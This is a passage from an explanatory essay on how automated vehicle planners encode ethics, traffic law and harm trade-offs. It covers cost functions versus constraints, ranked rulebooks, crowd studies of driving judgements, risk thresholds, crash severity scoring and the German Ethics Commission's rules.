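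But D'Amato and colleagues also count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, which causes a problem in another of Goodall's cases. A drunk man falls into the road in front of a driverless car, which could avoid him only by hitting an empty driverless car in the next lane. The duty-of-care approach would protect the empty car, whereas the three rules would save the man. Each approach gives a poor answer in one of the two cases because neither considers who is inside the other vehicle.

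### Whether traffic law should be a cost

Gerdes and Thornton argue that traffic law, unlike collision avoidance, should usually be treated as a cost, because that is how drivers treat it. People roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour and cross double yellow lines to get around double-parked cars. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to come to a full stop. Gerdes and Thornton worry that the public would not accept cars that held up traffic by following every law rigidly. Goodall makes a similar point about a car that stays behind a cyclist for miles because it will not edge over the line. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists this kind of overtaking among everyday choices that have no clearly best answer.

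These observations describe what drivers do, but they do not show that a company may make the same choice for every car it sells. Gerdes has since taken a stricter position. In 2022, he and his co-authors argued that developers should not treat the traffic code as one consideration to balance against others. They found no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule unless there is a threat of collision. They added that if automated cars obey the code, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that an automated vehicle should break the law only when it needs to avoid a collision.

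D'Amato and colleagues admit that this may make car journeys slower. If a rule restricts mobility without improving safety, they want developers to raise it with regulators. Their car can still pass a double-parked van where the law lets drivers cross the line to avoid an "obstruction", because the software may interpret the van as one. The two positions are therefore closer on the blocked lane than they first seem. They differ more on speed limits, since the 2016 position allows a car to slightly exceed the limit to keep up with traffic and the later one does not. The later position seems better for clear rules, because it leaves lawmakers to decide how much delay justifies an exception.

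Many research vehicles do not reliably obey lane markings under either approach. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a Chinese national competition in which 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among virtual traffic. 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and some crossed double solid yellow lines. This figure does not distinguish systems that gave the line too low a cost from those that had no representation of the rule at all, which would require looking at the software.

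### From a test vehicle to a four-tier planner

Gerdes and Thornton's mapping has run on a real car. Thornton, Pan and colleagues developed it further in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes the vehicle experiments. An autonomous car drove along an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. Its steering controller balanced following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Thornton drew on virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, to help choose the weight given to each goal. The experiments showed how different design choices affected the car's behaviour. They are good evidence that the mapping works in a vehicle, but they cannot settle which behaviour was right.

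A recent planner applies similar methods to many more rules, though so far only in simulation. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, sort nine families of driving rules into tiers for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, with penalties of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint, though it has the largest penalty.

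The published penalties show how the planner weighs some violations against others. The planner squares its slacks, so going 1 cm beyond the permitted road-edge margin incurs a penalty of 100 million × 0.01², or 10,000. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.32 metres per second, or a little over 1 km/h, incurs about the same penalty. If the engineers had measured speed in km/h, the same weights would have produced a different trade-off.

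Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner on 150 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving and just under 92% for two simpler planners. When all four tiers had the same moderate penalty, the shortfall against the human driving grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every penalty to 100 million widened it slightly, to 1.03 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that the ordering of the penalties helped more than their size.

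The planner had some weaknesses that the averages don't show. It did worse than the recorded drivers at staying on the drivable surface and within the speed limit, mainly in the hardest scenes. It had no dedicated term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs. The simulator also supplied exact positions, which real sensors cannot do.

Most plans took about 28 milliseconds to compute, but without a time limit the slowest took 5.7 seconds. The slow cases were concentrated in the scenes with the worst conditioning. This fits Gerdes and Thornton's warning about costs of very different sizes, although hard scenes may also be slow for other reasons.

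The planner records which constraints it relaxes and by how much, so an engineer can check whether it relaxed the right ones. It relaxed the route-following constraint on about 17% of time steps and the collision constraint on 2.5%. The collision constraint includes a 3-metre buffer, so relaxing it did not necessarily mean a crash.

### Whether a duty with a price is still a duty

If even collision avoidance can be outweighed, a strict deontologist would say it is wrong to call it a duty. Threshold deontologists accept that a duty can give way when enough is at stake, so for them it matters what the constraint gives way to.

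The car violates a soft constraint with a large enough unsquared penalty only when it cannot satisfy all its constraints at once. This is close to how people ordinarily think about conflicting duties. In the blocked-lane example, however, the problem was feasible because the car could satisfy every constraint by stopping behind the obstacle. It crossed the lane boundary only because waiting had a higher cost. Gerdes and Thornton say that a soft constraint normally holds until the problem becomes infeasible, so by that standard the boundary was a cost.

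That barely weakens their argument about lane markings, because they want traffic law to be a cost anyway. It would matter much more for pedestrians. If an engineer gave the car a soft constraint against hitting them but set the penalty too low, or squared it, the car would trade some of that duty for convenience without anyone having decided that it should. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that, although their penalties favour the higher tiers, a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh them.

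Gerdes and Thornton's constraints also differ from deontology because they concern what the car hits, whereas deontologists often care about how it came to hit it. Lin's rule against steering into someone who would otherwise be unharmed depends on what would have happened if the car had not swerved. The three collision rules cannot express this, so they treat hitting a pedestrian already in the car's path the same as swerving into another. D'Amato and colleagues' planner comes closer, but it has to keep track of who was involved in the original emergency.

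### What "never collide" means when nothing is certain

A constraint against collisions seems to need a yes-or-no answer about whether a trajectory will cause one, but the planner has only probabilities. If the constraint ruled out every trajectory with any chance of a collision, the car could not move.

One solution is to predict a single path for each road user and stay clear of it by some margin. Hajieghrary and colleagues do this, assuming that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. Another is to limit the probability of a collision. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 for each overtaking manoeuvre, a fleet that made a million of them, each exactly at the limit, would have about 100 collisions on average without breaking the rule.

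Either way, the duty contains a number that somebody chose. Goodall notes that the confidence a car needs before it crosses a double yellow line might depend on what it is trying to avoid, since a fallen pedestrian justifies more risk than a plastic bag. Engineers who set the threshold this way are weighing outcomes against each other, which the constraint was meant to prevent. More caution can also backfire. D'Amato and colleagues warn that requiring a car to keep too much distance from everyone may rule out the manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash.

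Thornton's thesis also includes a speed controller for pedestrian crossings, designed to set how hard the vehicle brakes or accelerates based on the current estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross. Thornton tested it on a vehicle on a closed course.

Radiation protection is a precedent for combining limits with trade-offs. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that it limits each person's dose and also uses optimisation. A similar rule for cars would cap the risk a car may impose on any one person, then reduce the total risk as far as is reasonable. This duty is workable, but it permits some collisions, so calling it "never collide" would be misleading.

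### Why one side calls the translation straightforward

Gerdes and Thornton write that translating philosophical concepts into their mathematical equivalents is "straightforward". Goodall is more doubtful, and sees a shortcoming of deontological ethics in reducing complex human values to computer code. The two views are compatible, because Gerdes and Thornton are discussing the mathematical form of the rules, while Goodall is concerned with their content. The vehicle experiments support the claim about form, but they cannot show whether crossing a line should cost 100 or 1,000. Gerdes and Thornton say that developing a reasonable set of costs and constraints needs further work.

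In one paper, D'Amato and colleagues call the translation from legal precedent to algorithm "far from trivial", but describe their own principles as straightforward to implement in a planner. The hard part is making the law precise enough to code. For example, US traffic codes require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which someone has to turn into a number before a constraint can use it.

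Gerdes and Thornton also hope that costs and constraints will help programmers, regulators and road users discuss a car's priorities openly. This is realistic for the blocked lane, where anyone can have an opinion on whether a car should wait 100 seconds before crossing. It is less realistic for a penalty of 100 million on a squared slack.

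## Ranking rules so that conflicts have an answer

People can argue about whether one rule should outrank another without knowing what a squared slack is. That makes a ranked list an attractive way to settle conflicts, and the best-known one comes from fiction. Goodall restates Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics for cars, roughly as follows:

1. The car must not injure people or stand by while they come to harm.
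2. It must do what people tell it, unless that would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others.

The ranking settles conflicts between laws. If a passenger orders the car to drive through a crowd, the first law overrides the order and the car stays put. But Asimov devised the laws as a literary device to expose the flaws in such a system, and Goodall gives two examples of how they fail when read literally. In one, the car may not brake hard because of whiplash. This creates a conflict within the first law when braking may hurt the passenger slightly and not braking may kill someone, so the car needs a measure of how badly each option breaks the law. In the other, the car refuses to leave the driveway because the order to drive to work falls under the second law, and any risk of injury, however small, overrides it. The first law would need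 a threshold below which the car can ignore risk.

### Rules as scores

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, defined each rule so that it measures how badly an outcome violates it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

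The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. Suppose a rule for a 45 km/h limit scores a car 0 if it always stays below that speed and 1 otherwise. If the car had to speed up past the limit for a moment, slowing down again would not lower its score. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so braking can lower the score considerably even when the car cannot avoid a collision.

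A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. Any two rules may be ranked one above the other, equal, or unranked. The order on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. When the rules form a single chain, this is lexicographic order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

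Rulebooks have no notion of infeasibility. They score every outcome, including the catastrophic ones, so the planner can always look for the least bad.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. For simplicity, the first three rules take only the values 0 and 1.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
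| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: ends at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance both sit between them, and nobody has ranked one against the other.

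Trajectory a is the shortest, but it loses to all the others because they do better on blockage, the highest-ranked rule. Trajectory c beats d because they tie on every rule ranked above path length, and c is shorter. That settles four of the six pairs. Trajectories b and c are incomparable under the rulebook. Trajectory b is worse on clearance, and c is worse on lane keeping. Only blockage ranks above either of those rules, and b and c tie on blockage, so neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason.

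Someone has to decide which rule takes priority before these pairs can be ranked. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and if clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. The nuTonomy engineers ran both versions on their planner with a stationary vehicle in the way. With lane keeping first, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle, while with clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

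### Refining a rulebook without undoing it

Censi and colleagues prove that three operations on a rulebook are safe, meaning that none of them reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contains. The first, which they call priority refinement, adds a missing priority.

Rule aggregation merges two rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights. Before the merger, one outcome beats another on these rules only if it is no worse on either. The weighted sum can also rank two outcomes when each is better on a different rule. In a nuTonomy test, a car had to change lanes before a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. The engineers combined a penalty for changing lanes too near the junction with a penalty for turning, and the weight on turning affected which path the car took. A rulebook can therefore still use weights, but only between rules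 that someone has ranked as equal.

Rule augmentation adds a new rule to the ranking, and it is safe only if the new rule goes at the bottom. For example, if an engineer put a rule favouring shorter paths at the top of the list above, trajectory a would become the best of the four, because it has the shortest path, which ends at the obstacle.

Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook that each region completes with local rules, such as which side of the road to use. The proof doesn't quite cover this example, because that rule can hardly rank below comfort. The international rulebook's writers would have to reserve a high place for it.

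### Two vehicles 12 metres ahead

In one nuTonomy experiment, the car could not avoid a crash. The engineers gave the planner of a Renault Zoe research car false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the engineers limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. It needed 9.5² ÷ (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop, so it would have hit even a stationary vehicle. With the vehicles approaching, a similar calculation shows that it would still have been moving at about 4 metres per second, or 15 km/h, on impact in its own lane.

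The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted alike, the best trajectory was to swerve into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake. The engineers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by someone else. Now the best trajectory was to stay in lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road. Censi and colleagues say this order captures the idea behind Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

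Under the second order, the car crashes at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. At 15 km/h the added harm may be small. But in a strict ranking no reduction in speed can compensate for fault, so the car would also stay in lane if that meant a crash at 50 km/h and swerving meant a scrape at 10. The moral case for this is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and Lin's rule against steering into someone who would otherwise be unharmed also requires staying in lane. The commercial case is that the maker avoids liability. The experiment shows that one change in the ranking can redirect a crash from one person to another, but not whether to make that change.

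### From 15 rules to 200

In 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. That count includes rare rules, such as not scaring farm animals. The ranking work grows much faster than the number of rules, because 15 rules form 105 pairs and 200 form 19,900.

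Sorting rules into groups makes them easier to rank. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules, which they describe as the most extensive formalised set to date. Even 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, most of them hard to interpret or justify. They therefore sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups so that every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. They can then adapt the ranking by moving whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, they might move progress above road compliance so that it can briefly drive against the traffic.

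Published rulebooks are still much closer to 15 rules than to 200. But a company that has moved away from rule-based planning, as nuTonomy's successor Motional has, can use a ranking of rules to grade the plans a learned planner proposes.

### Giving up the lowest rule first

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) built both a controller and a grading test from a ranked list of rules. Unlike a rulebook, which can leave some pairs of rules unranked, their list places each rule above, below or level with every other.

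The controller first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group and tries again. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest group alone, then the lowest two together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on. It penalises violations of the relaxed rules to keep them small, and it never relaxes the limits on steering, braking and acceleration. Three groups allow eight combinations, and each extra group doubles the number, so the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues expected would allow 4,096. The controller would rarely need to try them all, but a car replanning ten times a second has little time for even a few attempts. Hajieghrary and colleagues use widely separated penalties instead, partly because solving one tier at a time takes several optimisations per cycle. Work on strict ranking continues, for example in *Lexicographic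 Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

Xiao and colleagues tested eight ranked rules in three simulated scenes, with clearance from pedestrians at the top and the minimum speed limit at the bottom. In the first scene, the car could not keep its distance from both a moving and a parked vehicle at normal speed, because the required distance grew with speed. The car relaxed the minimum speed rule and drove through slowly, as a sensible driver would.

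The ranking worked less well in the third scene, where the car came up behind a parked vehicle from which a pedestrian had just got out. Stopping behind the vehicle broke only the minimum speed rule, so the ranking favoured it. Xiao and colleagues thought stopping might not be desirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules, and the car went round. This trajectory was worse by their own definition because it violated a higher-ranked rule. The problem was the same as with the blocked lane, and the researchers overrode the ranking to get the behaviour they wanted.

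Their grading test fails any trajectory for which the controller can find a better one. In the same scene, they drew a trajectory by hand that crossed the lane boundary slightly, with a violation score of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a little too close to a moving vehicle, with a score of 0.01. The controller found one that kept its distance from the vehicle and crossed the boundary about as much, but scored 0.742 for driving too slowly, so the hand-drawn trajectory failed. Scores on different rules are not in the same units, but probably few passengers or following drivers would agree with that result. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing a trajectory because of a slightly better alternative could make the failure rate too high, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

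### Rankings and people's judgements

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a ranking matches what people want. They created 92 traffic scenarios with 576 ways of driving through them. The 65 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. Participants watched two videos of the same scenario at a time and picked the more reasonable driving, making 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs. Helou and colleagues combined these judgements into one overall preference for each pair.

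Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It ranked all but 118 of the pairs, and its rankings matched the crowd's preference 78.9% of the time. In many of the unranked pairs, one option gave the car more room on the left and the other gave it more room on the right, and the experts had deliberately not ranked one side above the other. To rank every pair, the researchers added a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests learned from the data. They compared the result with models that used the same 14 violation scores but learned entirely from the crowd's choices.

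| Method | Agreement with the crowd's preference |
| --- | --- |
| Median participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |

The rulebook did about as well as the weighted sum, even though only the weights came from the data. Where participants were almost evenly split, its agreement fell to 57%, not much better than chance, but the learned models did little better on those pairs. The test was also easy in some respects, because the weather was always sunny, the scenes had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users never reacted to the car.

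The averages don't show where each method disagreed with participants. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, while 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook ranked collisions with pedestrians at the top, so it could not make this error. In another pair, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favoured the close pass because straying broke a higher-ranked rule, but all 14 participants preferred straying. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data.

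Chang and colleagues later ran their grouped rules on the same judgements and reached 80.9% agreement. When they chose the best order of groups separately for each scenario, always keeping safety-critical rules at the top, agreement rose to 86%. They chose each order using the same judgements they scored it against, so agreement would probably be lower on new scenarios. In one scenario where they changed the order, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the default order favoured swerving to restore the distance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A fixed order cannot account for this unless the rules distinguish who came too close to whom.

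### The one-in-a-billion problem

Strict ranking works well when every rule is pass or fail. Chang and colleagues score a trajectory by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four rules in a chain get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule then carries a penalty of 8, while breaking the other three together carries a penalty of only 7, so adding up the weights reproduces the ranking exactly. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) uses a similar method to predict other drivers' behaviour, assigning a single reward that is always higher for a trajectory of higher rank.

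If scores can take any value, lower rules can outweigh the top rule no matter how much weight it has. Only a strict ranking prevents this, because even the smallest difference on the top rule then determines the choice.

Suppose a car can set off now with a 2-in-a-billion chance of a fatal collision, or wait an hour for lighter traffic and reduce the chance to 1 in a billion. If collision risk ranks first, the car waits, even though one passenger's hour is worth nearly 3,000 times as much as the reduction in risk at the official US values for time and life. Goodall's car in the driveway illustrates the same problem. The difference in risk is also far smaller than a car's sensors and predictions can reliably detect. Since two estimates of risk almost never tie exactly, the top rule would decide nearly everything, often on the basis of noise, and the rules below it would have almost no effect.

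The nuTonomy examples avoid this because their scores have a floor. In the overtaking test, the clearance score was max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the gap to the stationary vehicle and C₀ is a threshold, the minimum required gap. Every trajectory that leaves a gap of at least C₀ scores zero, so these trajectories tie and the next rule decides between them.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives every rule an explicit threshold for risk. Let q be the risk that a driving policy will violate a rule, and γ the highest acceptable risk. The planner ranks policies by their excess risk:

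e = max(0, q − γ)

With γ set to 1 in 10 million, both of the car's options have zero excess on the collision rule, so the planner compares them on delay and the car sets off. If no policy meets the threshold, the planner minimises the risk as before.

Each rule can also have its own measure of risk. An average can hide rare disasters. For example, a policy that always does 1 unit of harm has the same average as one that does 100 units 1% of the time and none otherwise. Conditional value at risk, which Wongpiromsarn uses in a simulated motorway merge, averages only the worst outcomes, so over the worst 1% the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 100.

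Ignoring small differences between options can make a planner's preferences circular. Suppose three options have risks of 1, 1.6 and 2.2 in a billion and delays of 20, 10 and 0 minutes. If the planner ignores differences in risk below 1 in a billion, it ranks the second option above the first because the second is quicker, and the third above the second for the same reason. Yet it ranks the first above the third, because their risks differ by 1.2 in a billion. A fixed acceptable level for each rule cannot produce such a cycle.

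The threshold does make the car's behaviour change abruptly. Suppose the risk of death is 101 in a billion if the car sets off now and 100 in a billion, exactly the threshold, if it waits an hour. The car waits the hour to remove a risk of 1 in a billion, as it did before there was a threshold. Below the threshold, by contrast, it may take on a 1-in-10-million risk of death to save a single second, although at the official values that risk is worth about two minutes of one person's time.

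Whoever sets the threshold therefore still has to weigh safety against delay, but does so once, in advance. A ranking with thresholds is cruder than a good cost function because it treats almost identical risks very differently when they fall on either side of a threshold. However, it makes the trade-off readable to outsiders. A legislature could debate a limit such as "at most a 1-in-10-million risk of collision for each manoeuvre".

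### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues want national and global regulation, rather than engineers, to set the rules and rankings that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They put human safety at the top and regard all other priorities between groups of rules as open to discussion. The remaining choices would be implementation details that could differ between manufacturers.

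The unavoidable-collision test supports the first part of this view. Whether fault outranks speed at impact determines who gets hit, and those affected include drivers who never bought the car or agreed to its settings. The maker also has a financial interest in one of the two rankings.

Leaving the lower priorities to makers also has advantages. The balance between a smooth ride and a quick one mostly affects the passengers, who can choose another car or taxi service. Makers know their own vehicles, and ranking all 19,900 pairs of rules would be impractical for a regulator. The proof about refinement also gives this division of labour some support, because a maker who only adds missing priorities, merges equal rules or adds new rules at the bottom cannot reverse a preference in the public rulebook.

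It is hard to know which choices are mere details. The obstacle example left lane keeping and clearance unranked, as a detail that an implementation could settle. But if the obstacle is a cyclist, their ranking decides how much room the cyclist gets. A ranking is safe to leave open only if it affects no one but the maker's own customers, or if everyone else on the road would accept either order.

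Surveys like the Reasonable Crowd could inform a public debate but are a poor replacement for one. Helou and colleagues required participants to have long driving experience, which was sensible for judging driving but excluded people who only walk or cycle. Participants also compared videos without having to justify a rule that would apply to strangers.

A regulator would have to set the scoring and thresholds for any rule it cared about, as well as the order of the rules. Otherwise, a maker could comply fully with a public ranking and still change what its cars do by redefining a score or moving a threshold. When Chang and colleagues scored the rule about staying on the correct side of the road using only the car's centre instead of its whole outline, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs, even though the ranking stayed the same.

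## Putting numbers on harm and sharing risk between people

A regulator who wanted to fix how a rule scores its violations would soon have to say how bad one crash is compared with another. Goodall put that judgement into a formula in 2014. A car that could not avoid danger would score each possible trajectory like this:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

X is the set of outcomes that one trajectory could lead to, and x is any one of them. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that trajectory. The severity function, s, gives each outcome a number for how bad it is. The car multiplies severity by probability for each outcome, adds up the products and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. According to Goodall, working out the possible choices, outcomes and probabilities is the most technically complex part, but the severity function is the most morally difficult.

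### A bus on a bridge

In Goodall's example, adapted from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash only if the bus swings back into its own lane. The bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and otherwise the vehicles will collide at their corners, which is more dangerous than a head-on crash.

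Goodall gave no severity scores, so suppose a severe crash scores 10 for each vehicle involved and a moderate one scores 4. Suppose also that squeezing past has a 90% chance of ending in a severe crash.

| Option | Calculation | Total if "moderate" is 4 | Total if "moderate" is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the bridge | 1 × 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 2 × moderate | 8 | 12 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 × 2 × 10 | 18 | 18 |

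The car hits the bus if "moderate" is set at 4 and drives off the bridge if it is set at 6, even though the physics, sensor readings and predictions are the same in both cases. The choice changes at 5, and no crash test can establish whether a moderate crash is four-tenths or six-tenths as bad as a severe one. The result is much less sensitive to the prediction about the bus. With the first set of severities, the chance of a crash would have to fall from 90% to below 40% for squeezing past to become the best option.

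Counting by vehicle is also a choice. Goodall asks whether it should matter how many passengers the bus has, or whether they are children. Suppose the formula counts people instead of vehicles, the car has one occupant, and "moderate" scores 4 again. Hitting an empty driverless bus scores 4, and hitting a bus with only a driver scores 8. Adding one passenger raises the score to 12, so the car drives off the bridge. This assumes that the people on the bus would be hurt as badly as the person in the car, which is unlikely because a bus is much heavier. A severity function therefore needs a model of who gets hurt in a crash as well as a rating of how bad each injury is.

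### Money, statistical lives, injuries and energy

Money is the most obvious scale for harm, because insurers already estimate what crashes cost. It also makes a dented door and a broken leg easy to add together. But as Goodall points out, a car that minimises cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles whenever it had the choice. He wanted a safety metric independent of insurance industry standards.

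Governments use a different figure, the value of a statistical life. The US figure, $9.4 million in 2015 guidance, means that it is worth spending $940 per person to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from each of 10,000 people. It is not a price for killing someone. Goodall later observed that people do not consult it when rescuing trapped miners, and he suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Exposing ten people to a 10% risk of death and killing one person for certain both mean one expected death, so the ordinary formula rates them equally. Under Goodall's suggestion, the certain death would count for more, so the car would spread the risk over the ten people.

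Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (almost always fatal), and call a patient's worst grade anywhere on the body the MAIS. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure harm as the probability of a MAIS of 3 or more, meaning at least one serious injury. They chose not to decide whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. Their measure therefore counts a broken thigh and a death the same, since both pass the threshold. If two collisions each have a 30% chance of causing serious injury, they get the same score even if the injuries in one are far more likely to be fatal.

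Impact energy, which the nuTonomy engineers suggested for collisions with people, can be calculated without medical judgement. But it is a poor guide for choosing between people, because an impact that would leave a belted driver unhurt could kill a cyclist. Energy also keeps rising with speed, while the chance of a serious injury levels off as it approaches 100%.

The injury scale seems the best of these for comparing collisions that hurt people, because researchers can check it against crash records and it does not depend on the value of anyone's car. Someone still has to decide how many injuries of one grade are as bad as one injury of the next.

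### The helmet problem

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. If the helmet lowers the rider's chance of dying from 15% to 10%, a car that minimises expected deaths will always hit the rider with the helmet. For the same reason, Goodall notes, if it had to hit one of two cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. Minimising expected deaths therefore makes people who paid for safety more likely to be hit.

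This would give riders only a tiny incentive to stop wearing helmets. Suppose a rider has a 1-in-100 chance of a bad crash each year, and a 1-in-a-million chance of being one of two riders between whom a car must choose. The helmet saves 500 lives per million riders a year in ordinary crashes. Being the target instead of having an even chance would add 0.05 deaths per million riders a year, so a sensible rider would still wear the helmet. The stronger objection is that it is unfair to hit a rider because she took a precaution.

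The car could ignore helmets and choose at random. The average risk of death in such a crash would then be 12.5% instead of 10%, which means 2.5 more deaths in every hundred of these crashes. Accepting those deaths for the sake of fairness seems justified in a case this rare, but someone who cares only about the number of deaths would reject the random choice.

Similar problems arise with facts about people's bodies. Goodall cites the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that in similar collisions a female driver is 28% more likely to die than a male driver of about the same age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that recognised faces and minimised deaths would therefore steer towards young, sober men.

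Removing such facts from the software does not always remove their effects. Goodall gives the example of a car that keeps a longer gap behind vehicles that tend to do more damage in a crash. Heavier vehicles get more room, so over time more of the car's crashes are with small, cheap vehicles. Their owners may be poorer, so the rule can shift risk onto poorer people even though its formula does not include income.

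### Which facts about people may count

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write ethical guidelines. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission (2017) produced 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

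Rule 9 would stop a car from using Evans's figures. It does not clearly cover the helmet, which is equipment rather than part of a person's constitution.

The commission allows a program that reduces the number of injuries, but once the potential victims are identifiable, the car may not sacrifice one of them to save the others. It reasons that nobody knows beforehand who will be in which crash, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

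If "equally" is read strictly, the condition would rule out almost any real safety measure. Suppose a program cuts a driver's yearly risk of death from 50 in a million to 30, and a cyclist's from 100 in a million to 40. Both gain, but the cyclist gains more in both absolute and percentage terms. A looser condition, that nobody's risk may rise, keeps the logic of the vaccination argument and seems more sensible. But it would still forbid a program that put car occupants at slightly more risk to make pedestrians much safer.

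The Ethics Commission also left open what a vehicle should do when several people are already in imminent danger. It thought it reasonable to require the action that would kill the fewest people, but its members could not reach a consensus. The bridge is arguably such a case, since the bus threatens everyone involved. A planner still has to return a trajectory in these cases, so it cannot leave the question for further study as a commission can.

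Its position on self-sacrifice is no easier to program. The report describes a car on a hillside road that must go over the edge or risk killing children playing in the road. It holds that nobody may oblige a car's occupant to die for others, but also repeats that people involved in traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. These two principles conflict if the children count as uninvolved, a term the rules do not define.

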